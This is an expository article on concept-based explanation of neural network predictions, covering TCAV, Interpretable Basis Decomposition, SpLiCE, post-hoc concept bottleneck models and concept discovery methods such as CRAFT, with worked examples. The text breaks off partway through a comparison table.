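# Explaining model predictions by combining multiple concept directions

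## What does a single concept direction say about a prediction?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of unlabeled numbers. Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside such networks) that relates these numbers to properties people can name, such as stripes, wheels or a negative opinion. Many of its methods represent each property as a direction in the space of the network's internal states. They explain a prediction by combining several directions and attributing a share of the result to each. The simplest case is to test a single direction on its own.

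Splitting a network at a chosen layer gives two functions. The first, $h$, maps an input $x$ to a vector of $m$ activations. The second, the prediction head $g$, maps those activations to the output, so the whole model is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. In a classifier, the head produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. A concept direction is a vector $v$ in the same $m$-dimensional space that represents one human-describable property. Which layer to use depends on the property. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that simple classifiers could recognise colours from the activations at every depth of an image network, while their accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers.

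### Why directions and not neurons

A single neuron, meaning one of the $m$ coordinates, sometimes corresponds to one concept. For example, certain image networks contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Explaining a prediction by that neuron's activity would leave four candidate reasons. In some layers, the coordinates themselves are also arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that one can transform a model's word vectors with an invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

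Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular vectors, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which activity along one direction produces a weak signal along its neighbours. If the features are sparse, each absent from most inputs, interference stays low because neighbouring features seldom occur together.

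Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 also shows up at strength 0.31 on each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons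 for every feature.

The search for directions also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations are approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i$, where the weight $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses lies along a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are universal, disentangled linear directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, the standard design of language models. The weak version has plenty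 of support, including directions for film-review sentiment and the latitude of cities, but no single failure to find a direction could refute it.

Lee and colleagues would therefore limit each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. For example, in 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers that read its activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". How well a direction captured the state of the board therefore depended on how the pieces were labelled. Even 99% accuracy shows only that a classifier can read the concept from the activations, not that the rest of the network uses it.

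### TCAV, step by step

Kim and colleagues devised Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to connect a readable concept with the model's output. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and the network needs no retraining. In one of their experiments, 30 images per concept were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, and the concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side.

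Next comes the prediction head. Write $g_k$ for the logit of class $k$, here "zebra". For a photograph $x$, the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

measures how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move from their present position in the direction of $v$. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this holds:

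$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images with the label $k$. A score of 0.9 means that the push raises the logit in nine zebra photographs out of ten.

A high score from a single run is weak evidence that a concept matters to the prediction. A linear classifier finds some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, and if the head is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so a meaningless direction scores either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random counterexamples each time. They accept a concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the same safeguard as a comparison with random concepts, which use random images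 in place of concept examples. The test has ruled out misleading results, such as a high score for the concept "dotted" on zebras in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

Most of the remaining results were expected. Red mattered for fire engines, and stripes mattered for zebras. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although the network's class labels did not include gender.

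Kim and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to see how much it had relied on the picture itself. Every network relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, while for cucumbers the reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less trustworthy. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. When fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, the experiment tested only one kind of shortcut in a small artificial dataset, and the experimenters knew in advance which two concepts to compare.

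The method also assumes that a flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from other examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that sorts tigers, lions, cows and zebras into four well-separated clusters. If the tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, no straight line has both on one side and the lions and cows on the other. "Striped" then has no good concept activation vector, even though the network distinguishes all four animals well.

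### Detecting a concept and encoding it

Even when the boundary is clean, the direction that best *detects* a concept in the activations can differ from the direction along which the model *encodes* it. TCAV uses the detecting direction to answer a question about the encoding direction.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose that stripes add 1 to the first coordinate of the activations and nothing to the second, while the brightness of the background, which varies widely from picture to picture, adds the same amount $b$ to both. A picture then has the activations $(s + b,\; b)$, with $s = 1$ if there are stripes and $s = 0$ if not. The model encodes stripes along $(1, 0)$, but the first coordinate alone is a poor detector because a bright background also raises it. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $(s + b) - b = s$, a perfect detector, so the classifier's weights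 point along $(1, -1)$. The second entry serves only to cancel the background.

Suppose a head's logit equals the second coordinate. Adding stripes to a picture does not change this logit, but the derivative along $(1, -1)$ is negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to count against the class. If the logit is instead the sum of the two coordinates, adding stripes raises it by 1, but the derivative along $(1, -1)$ is zero. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not reveal either error, because the classifier would find the same direction in every run.

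In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use the detecting direction, which they call the decoding direction, to find out what an activation vector contains. They use the encoding direction to assess a concept's influence on the output. They regard concept activation vectors as approximations of the detecting direction.

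The encoding direction is often easy to estimate by subtracting the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example this yields $(1, 0)$, provided that striped pictures are not also brighter on average, because correlated concepts distort the estimate. A second method comes from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that multiplying a classifier's weights $w$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its inputs recovers the underlying pattern, $a = \Sigma w$. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this correction because the raw weights cannot be interpreted directly in physiological terms. For the striped pictures, $\Sigma w$ also points along $(1, 0)$ when brightness is independent of stripes.

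In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of finding a concept's direction in trained image classifiers. One takes the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept, and the other uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. To find the true direction, they added a concept to images, such as a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured how the activations shifted. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true shift, but the weights were better at telling the two groups apart.

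The choice also changed TCAV's results. Pahde and colleagues built ten classes of synthetic birds, each defined by a single body part, with all other parts random, so that the defining part was the only valid cue to the class. A correct test should find the strongest possible dependence on that part. TCAV did so in all three networks they tried when it used the difference of averages, but in only one when it used classifier weights. They still consider classifier weights the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in an input.

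### What the score leaves out

Even if the direction is right, the TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative. A concept that raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.01 in every photograph gets a score of 1, as does one that raises it at a rate of 5. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead, but the derivative only measures how quickly the logit would change as more of the concept was added. A photograph without stripes can have a large positive derivative, because adding stripes would raise its logit. To calculate the concept's contribution to that one prediction, one also needs to know how much of the concept the activations contain and what baseline to measure it from. The TCAV score doesn't include this information because it describes the whole class.

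A single concept's score also doesn't measure how much other concepts contribute. If stripes score 0.9, hooves 0.8 and grassland 0.8, each score is a separate fraction of the photographs, and their sum has no meaning. A variant called relative TCAV trains the classifier to separate one concept from related ones, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. This helps rank the concepts but doesn't divide the logit among them. A derivative along one direction also doesn't show what happens when two concepts change together, as in an exclusive-or, where the effect of each depends on the other.

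Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may each have a small effect on a prediction while nobody has thought to test the one that matters most. This omission would not lower any TCAV score. The scores also don't measure how much a concept contributes to a prediction. If a photograph has a zebra logit of 12 and stripes have a TCAV score of 0.95 for the class, stripes may account for 11 of the 12 points or for half a point.

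## How can a prediction be split among concepts named in advance?

A zebra logit of 12 is easiest to divide among stripes, hooves and grassland when the prediction head is linear, as in many image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of such a classifier produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image. The network averages these vectors into a single vector $a$ and computes the logit of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the learned weights of the class and $b_k$ is a constant. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) splits this logit by writing $w_k$ as a weighted sum of concept directions.

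### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

The concepts come from Broden, a collection of images in which annotators labelled objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel. Zhou and colleagues kept the objects and parts that had at least ten images, which left 660 concepts in about 30,000 images. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to decide, from the activation vector at one position in the grid, whether the concept appears there. They used 20 negative examples for every positive one and, in five rounds of training, sought out the negatives that were hardest to classify.

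The concept direction $q_c$ is the classifier's weight vector, centred and rescaled to length 1. Without the rescaling, a concept could look important only because its classifier had large weights. The classifiers' mean average precision, which is 1 when every classifier ranks all true examples above all false ones, was 0.625 for the older AlexNet and 0.804 for ResNet50.

The next step writes the class weight vector as

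$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r,$$

with the coefficients $s_i$ chosen to make the residual $r$ as short as possible. Every coefficient must be positive, because a negated concept such as "minus sofa" is hard to interpret. The list should also be short, so the algorithm builds it greedily. It tries each candidate concept in turn, refits all the coefficients, keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual, and then looks for the next one.

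These coefficients belong to the class, so "living room" has the same ones for every photograph. To explain one photograph, take the dot product of both sides with its activations:

$$w_k \cdot a + b_k = s_1 (q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b_k.$$

The term $s_i (q_i \cdot a)$ is the contribution of concept $i$. The terms add up exactly to the logit because the sum includes the residual.

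Suppose that the class "bus" has the weights $w = (2, 1, 1)$ and a constant of zero, and that the dictionary contains "wheel", $q_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and "window", $q_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Only "window" has a second coordinate, so its coefficient must be $1/0.8 = 1.25$. This also supplies 0.75 of the first coordinate and leaves 1.25 for "wheel". Neither concept has a third coordinate, so the residual is $(0, 0, 1)$. For a photograph with the activations $a = (1, 2, 0.5)$, the split is:

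- wheel: $1.25 \times 1 = 1.25$
- window: $1.25 \times (0.6 + 1.6) = 2.75$
- residual: $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$

The sum is 4.5, which equals $w \cdot a$. But the share of "wheel" depends on the rest of the dictionary. If "wheel" were the only concept, its coefficient would be 2 and its contribution 2. Adding "window" lowers the contribution of "wheel" to 1.25 because the two directions overlap, even though the network hasn't changed.

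The same algebra produces a heatmap for each concept. Because $a$ is an average over the grid, we can calculate each concept's contribution at every position before averaging. If the photograph had only two regions, with activations $(2, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, then "window" would score 5.5 in the first and 0 in the second, for an average of 2.75. The residual would come entirely from the second region, where neither concept scores. An ordinary class activation map shows only the sum of all these maps.

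Some networks have several layers after the grid, so no single $w_k$ exists. For these networks, Zhou and colleagues decompose the average gradient of the logit, and each image gets its own set of concepts. The terms may not add up to the logit, because a gradient describes only how the head responds to small changes.

### Reading an explanation and its residual

In one example, a network classified a photograph as "topiary garden". The explanation assigned 20.99% of the score to hedge, 7.57% to palm, 6.60% to tail, 5.72% to brush, 5.17% to sculpture, 4.53% to sheep and 3.44% to flower. The remaining 45.97% was residual. Hedge is a sensible top concept for this class. Tail and sheep make sense if the network responds to bushes clipped into animals, but they would also appear, with the same percentages, if the "sheep" classifier had learned to detect woolly textures.

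Similar doubts apply when an explanation seems to expose a mistake. The network VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk and a market, but "airplane" was among the main contributions to the first prediction and "sofa" to the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may have been right for the wrong reasons, since ResNet18 gave the same answers with more relevant concepts. Crowdworkers preferred these explanations to single heatmaps, but we can't tell from their preference whether VGG16 relied on something aircraft-like or the "airplane" classifier responded to the wrong thing.

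For scene classification with ResNet50, the mean residual was 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour is orthogonal to the explained concepts. Much of that behaviour could still depend on properties people can name. The dictionary contained only objects and parts, so a class that depends on colour or material could leave a large residual. The dictionary's 660 directions also cannot span the space of ResNet50's activation vectors, which have 2,048 coordinates. Zhou and colleagues do allow that even a vast dictionary might leave a residual, because some visual features may match no human concept.

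Part of a named concept's influence can also end up in the residual. In the earlier example of stripes and background brightness, the stripe classifier pointed along $(1, -1)$, so TCAV missed the 1 point that stripes added to the logit of a head with the weights $(1, 1)$. If the dictionary also contains a brightness classifier, $(0, 1)$, then

$$(1, 1) = 1 \cdot (1, -1) + 2 \cdot (0, 1),$$

and stripes get the correct coefficient of 1. If brightness is missing, the best coefficient for stripes is zero and the whole weight vector becomes residual. So combining several directions can correct an error that one direction makes, but only if the dictionary includes the concepts that interfere.

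A small residual contribution in one image is weak evidence that the dictionary is adequate. If "window" is the only concept in the bus example, its coefficient is 2 and it contributes 4.4 to the logit of 4.5, while the residual contributes 0.1. But the residual vector is $(0.8, -0.6, 1)$, more than half as long as $w$. Its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in this photograph but might not in another, so the residual vector's length and its share of the score are both worth reporting.

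### Splitting the activations instead

Interpretable Basis Decomposition divides up the class weights, but one can instead divide up the activations and calculate how much each part adds to the logit. The two approaches can explain the same prediction differently. If the bus photograph's activations $(1, 2, 0.5)$ are fitted as a sum of non-negative amounts of "wheel" and "window", the closest fit uses 2.2 units of "window" and no "wheel". Each unit of "window" adds $w \cdot q_2 = 2$ to the logit, so "window" gets 4.4, "wheel" gets 0 and the residual gets 0.1. Dividing up the weights gave "window" 2.75, "wheel" 1.25 and the residual 0.5. Both sets of contributions add up to 4.5, so the total is no reason to prefer either approach.

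In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) split CLIP's activations in this way. CLIP maps images and texts into a shared space where a picture lies near its caption, so its text encoder can turn any word into a direction, and building a dictionary requires no labelled pictures. SpLiCE uses the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates.

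Before the split, SpLiCE has to correct for a gap between the two kinds of input. CLIP's image vectors cluster in one narrow cone and its text vectors in another, so positive amounts of words could not add up to an image. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the image, subtracts the average concept vector from each word, and rescales the results to length 1. It then solves

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \; \|Cu - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j u_j,$$

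where $z$ is the corrected image vector, the columns of $C$ are the corrected word vectors, and $u_j$ is the amount of word $j$. The penalty $\lambda$ drives most amounts to exactly zero. In most of the experiments, 5 to 20 of the 15,000 entries remained. To rebuild the original embedding, SpLiCE adds the average image vector back.

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Bhalla and colleagues repeated this with the rebuilt vectors, using 20 to 35 concepts per image. Accuracy fell most on VOC 2007, from 0.92 to 0.83. It fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on the object dataset Caltech101 and from 0.67 to 0.66 on the scene dataset SUN397. With 512 concepts per image, ImageNet accuracy matched the original 0.552, but an explanation that long is not easy to read.

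The amounts also revealed patterns in the data. Monarch butterflies in ImageNet were strongly associated with "lilac flowers", and a manual check found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation pictures. In another experiment, setting the amount of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of faces lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender hardly changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. So the glasses concept carries much of the relevant information, though accuracy stayed well above the level expected if the model's answers had become useless.

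However, the rebuilt vectors are not close copies of the originals. Measured by the angle between the two, the word dictionary often did no better than a dictionary of random vectors, even though it was far better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to information without semantic content, which a dictionary of words isn't meant to capture. The classification results fit that view, but they come from tasks whose categories are easy to put into words, so they are weaker evidence for tasks that depend on, say, an object's exact position. Short phrases were a limitation even for ordinary categories. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly.

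SpLiCE describes what an embedding contains, but a large amount of "coffee" may not affect a given prediction. The contribution of "coffee" to a class score is its amount multiplied by the similarity between the "coffee" vector and the class vector. The average image vector also contributes to the score, although it doesn't correspond to any word.

### Predicting from the concepts

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as primarily an interpretation method. Other methods use the concept values to make the prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced networks that must pass all their information through a layer with one unit per named concept. Training such a network normally requires concept labels for every training image.

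Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove this requirement by converting an existing network. They get each concept's direction $c_i$ either from a linear classifier, as in TCAV, typically trained on 50 pairs of images, or from CLIP's text encoder. The concept's score for an image is $a \cdot c_i / \|c_i\|^2$. They then replace the network's last layer with a sparse linear classifier trained to predict the class from the concept scores. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight in the new classifier.

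When the concepts are insufficient, a hybrid version adds a second linear predictor that uses the complete activation vector. This predictor trains only after the concept weights are fixed, so that it learns to correct the remaining errors. The following table gives the results with labelled concepts as accuracies, except for COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) and the two skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC (area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5).

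| Dataset | Original model | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight concepts were nearly enough for HAM10000, but 170 were far too few for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy but makes the explanation less complete, since the second predictor can also use information about the named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models on biased data, such as images in which tables always appeared with dogs, and tested them on data without the bias. Removing the misleading concept and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy from 0.656 to 0.750 in the concept-only version, but from 0.657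 to 0.713 in the hybrid.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, try to make the second predictor unnecessary by choosing concepts that can rebuild the activations. Their method, PCBM-ReD, first uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions in CLIP's image embeddings. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each direction most strongly. Another model condenses the descriptions into short phrases and scores them for relevance and visibility, and the method keeps phrases that score above 6 out of 10. CLIP's text vectors for these phrases then form the dictionary, so each direction has a name before the method explains any prediction.

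A greedy algorithm then selects the phrases that together rebuild a sample of image embeddings most accurately, and rejects any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already selected. For each image, a second greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit finds the amounts $u_j$ of the selected phrases:

$$a = \sum_j u_j c_j + \epsilon.$$

PCBM-ReD discards the residual $\epsilon$ and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt vector. If $v_k$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $k$, phrase $j$ contributes $u_j (v_k \cdot c_j)$ to that class's logit.

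PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy across eleven datasets, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet (84.48% against 83.90%) but less accurate on skin lesions (81.39% against 83.18%). Gong and colleagues note that general-purpose language models may struggle to describe tumours in the proper terms.

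This accuracy requires many phrases. Gong and colleagues tuned the number of phrases per image within a range that started at 650, and the embeddings of the CLIP model they used have 768 dimensions. In a space of that size, 650 independent directions can rebuild most of almost any vector, whatever the phrases mean. Smaller dictionaries also worked, and accuracy on three datasets nearly levelled off at 300 concepts, but a typical explanation shows only three phrases. Some of those phrases are also puzzling. For example, "An animal with a black-tipped tail" was among the top three for both a cockerel and a Tibetan terrier.

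### Explaining a classifier or replacing it

Interpretable Basis Decomposition leaves the network unchanged and reports the part of the prediction that the concepts don't cover. A post-hoc bottleneck trains a new classifier, and the concepts' contributions add up to that classifier's logit. These contributions explain a hospital's diagnoses only if the hospital uses the new classifier, because they don't describe the original network.

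A concept model can be as accurate as the original model and still make different predictions, because accuracy only compares predictions with the correct labels. Two classifiers that are each right 87% of the time could disagree on as many as 26% of images. Even when they agree, they may do so for different reasons. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3 to generate the concept list for an ImageNet classifier twice. The two lists led to 4,523 and 4,380 concepts and to accuracies of 71.95% and 71.89%. However, the explanations of individual images differed, and concepts that appeared in both, such as "toiletries", made different contributions.

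A classifier's accuracy does not show that its concept scores measure what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random vectors and trained the final classifier as usual. On CIFAR-100, the random directions performed about as well as the same number of named concepts. This can happen because, if the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, their scores along $m$ random directions almost always determine them. The final classifier can then recover the activations and copy the original model's decision.

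To test whether concept scores match their names, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true colour, texture and shape they knew. They trained the concept directions on pictures that looked quite different but had the same concept labels. The final classifier still identified every object. When they replaced it with one that applied the correct rule to the concept scores, so that "red", "striped" and "square" together meant a red striped square, accuracy fell to 21%. With concept labels from an automatic object detector, accuracy fell to 4%, just above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The trained classifier had learned to use scores that did not match their names. Its logits would still divide exactly among "red", "striped" and "square", but the share labelled "red" would not measure the effect of redness.

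## How are concepts found when nobody has named them?

Zhou and colleagues could explain predictions only in terms of objects and parts, because their dictionary contained nothing else. In concept discovery, an algorithm first finds directions that recur in the activations, and people then work out what each direction stands for. This can turn up concepts that nobody thought to test, though some of the directions may not match any human idea.

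Most discovery methods start by running $n$ images, or pieces of images, through the network and stacking the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$Z \approx U V^\top.$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are the concept directions, which together form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one item contains. Without further conditions the problem has no single answer, because for any invertible matrix $R$ the tables $UR$ and $VR^{-\top}$ have the same product as $U$ and $V$. Each method therefore adds a constraint, and the constraint determines what counts as a concept. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several apparently unrelated methods minimise the same reconstruction error, $\|Z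 - UV^\top\|^2$, under different constraints:

- k-means clustering: each row of $U$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every item has exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): neither $U$ nor $V$ contains a negative number, so concepts can only add to each other.
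- Sparse autoencoders: a small network computes $U$, and each row has only a few non-zero entries, often out of thousands.

Signal processing had studied this family of problems for decades under the name of dictionary learning.

### One small matrix, factored three ways

Suppose that four crops from photographs of buses have the activations

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 5 \\ 4 & 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

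In every row, the third number is the sum of the first two. A row $(p, q, p+q)$ equals $p\,(1,0,1) + q\,(0,1,1)$, so we can write down a non-negative factorisation at once:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If crop 1 shows only a wheel and crop 2 only a window, we can name the two directions after them. Crop 3 then contains 2 units of wheel and 3 of window.

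Apart from rescaling, "wheel" and "window" are the only pair of non-negative directions that rebuilds this matrix exactly. Both directions must have the form $(p, q, p+q)$. One must have $q = 0$ to rebuild crop 1, and the other must have $p = 0$ to rebuild crop 2. If the data consisted only of crops 3 and 4, their own activations, $(2,3,5)$ and $(4,3,7)$, would work just as well as "wheel" and "window". NMF can therefore separate two concepts reliably only if the data contain enough examples of one without the other.

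K-means with two clusters gives a different result. The smallest error comes from grouping crops 1 and 2 together and crops 3 and 4 together. The centre of the first cluster is $(1, 1.5, 2.5)$, a mixture of wheel and window, although neither crop in the cluster contains both.

Without subtracting the average, PCA rebuilds the matrix exactly from two directions, roughly $(0.39, 0.42, 0.82)$ and $(0.72, -0.70, 0.02)$. The first responds to wheels and windows alike, and the second to wheels minus windows. They are perpendicular, as PCA requires, but "wheel minus window" is an awkward concept to use in an explanation.

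### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) in 2019. It cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, enlarges each segment to the size the network expects, and fills the space around it with a constant value. It then groups the segments' activations with k-means and uses each cluster's centre as a concept direction. ACE discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those from a single image, and ranks the rest with TCAV.

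ACE removed the need for labelled concept examples, but it assigns each image segment to one cluster, even if the segment shows both a wheel and a window. The artificial filling around a segment can also affect the activations, and removing outlier segments may discard information. Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the clustering with matrix factorisation, typically non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), so that one region can contain several concepts. ICE factorises the grid of activations before the network averages them, which preserves where each concept occurs.

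Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. A factorisation makes position part of the concept if each row of $Z$ holds the activations for the whole grid, but if each row holds the activations for one position, both patches of grass can share a direction.

CRAFT avoids the issue by factoring the averaged activations of image crops. To explain the class "chain saw", it collects the images that the network classifies as chain saws, correctly or not, because choosing images by their correct labels could hide the network's mistakes. It cuts random crops from these images and resizes them to the normal input size. The crops are less artificial than ACE's filled-in segments because many modern networks are trained on such crops. NMF then finds the dictionary. It requires non-negative activations,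 which any layer that ends in a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) provides. For "chain saw", the directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT ranks them by how much the output varies when their amounts change.

Some directions remain hard to understand because the later layers of a classifier merge different properties of the same class. CRAFT recursively splits these unclear concepts into sub-concepts. For each one, it takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factors their activations from an earlier layer.

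To test whether sub-concepts were more coherent than the original concepts, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, four of them from one concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine learning experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). Non-experts' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% ($p = 0.043$). When asked whether the concept or its sub-concept suited a crop better, both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. Splitting concepts therefore seems to help, though the first test shows only a small gain.

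CRAFT also draws a heatmap for each concept, which requires knowing how the amount of the concept would change if a pixel changed. With the dictionary fixed, the amounts in a new image with activations $a$ are the solution of

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \|a - Vu\|^2.$$

An algorithm finds this solution in many small steps, and tracing a derivative through all of them would be slow. Implicit differentiation starts instead from the conditions that any solution satisfies. Let $V_+$ contain only the directions with positive amounts $u_+$. At the solution, changing these amounts slightly cannot reduce the error, so

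$$V_+^\top (a - V_+ u_+) = 0, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad u_+ = (V_+^\top V_+)^{-1} V_+^\top a.$$

As long as the same concepts stay active, the matrix that multiplies $a$ is the derivative of the concept amounts with respect to $a$. For crop 3 of the bus example, the amount of "wheel" is $(2a_1 - a_2 + a_3)/3 = (4 - 3 + 5)/3 = 2$. Raising the second coordinate lowers this amount because "window" then accounts for more of the third. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network, extends the derivative from the activations to the pixels.

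A ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which regions mattered but not why. CRAFT located two concepts in those regions: "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network mistook the legs of the spacesuit for ski pants because it had probably never seen a spacesuit's legs in training. This explanation makes sense, but, like "sheep" in the topiary example, "ski pants" could be a misleading name for a texture, in this case that of thick, creased fabric.

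A larger experiment measured whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. For a network that separated huskies from wolves using a biased cue, participants' accuracy over three sessions averaged 94.5% with CRAFT, 71.0% with ACE and 61.6% without explanations. On a difficult task with fossil leaves, CRAFT raised accuracy from 75.2% to 86.1%, only slightly above the best heatmaps. But for two similar species of fox, participants did worse with CRAFT (52.2%) than without explanations (59.9%). The concepts were useful when people could recognise the cue that the network relied on.

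### How the classical methods compare

In the 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the averages for ResNet50. Lower is better in every row except the second.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
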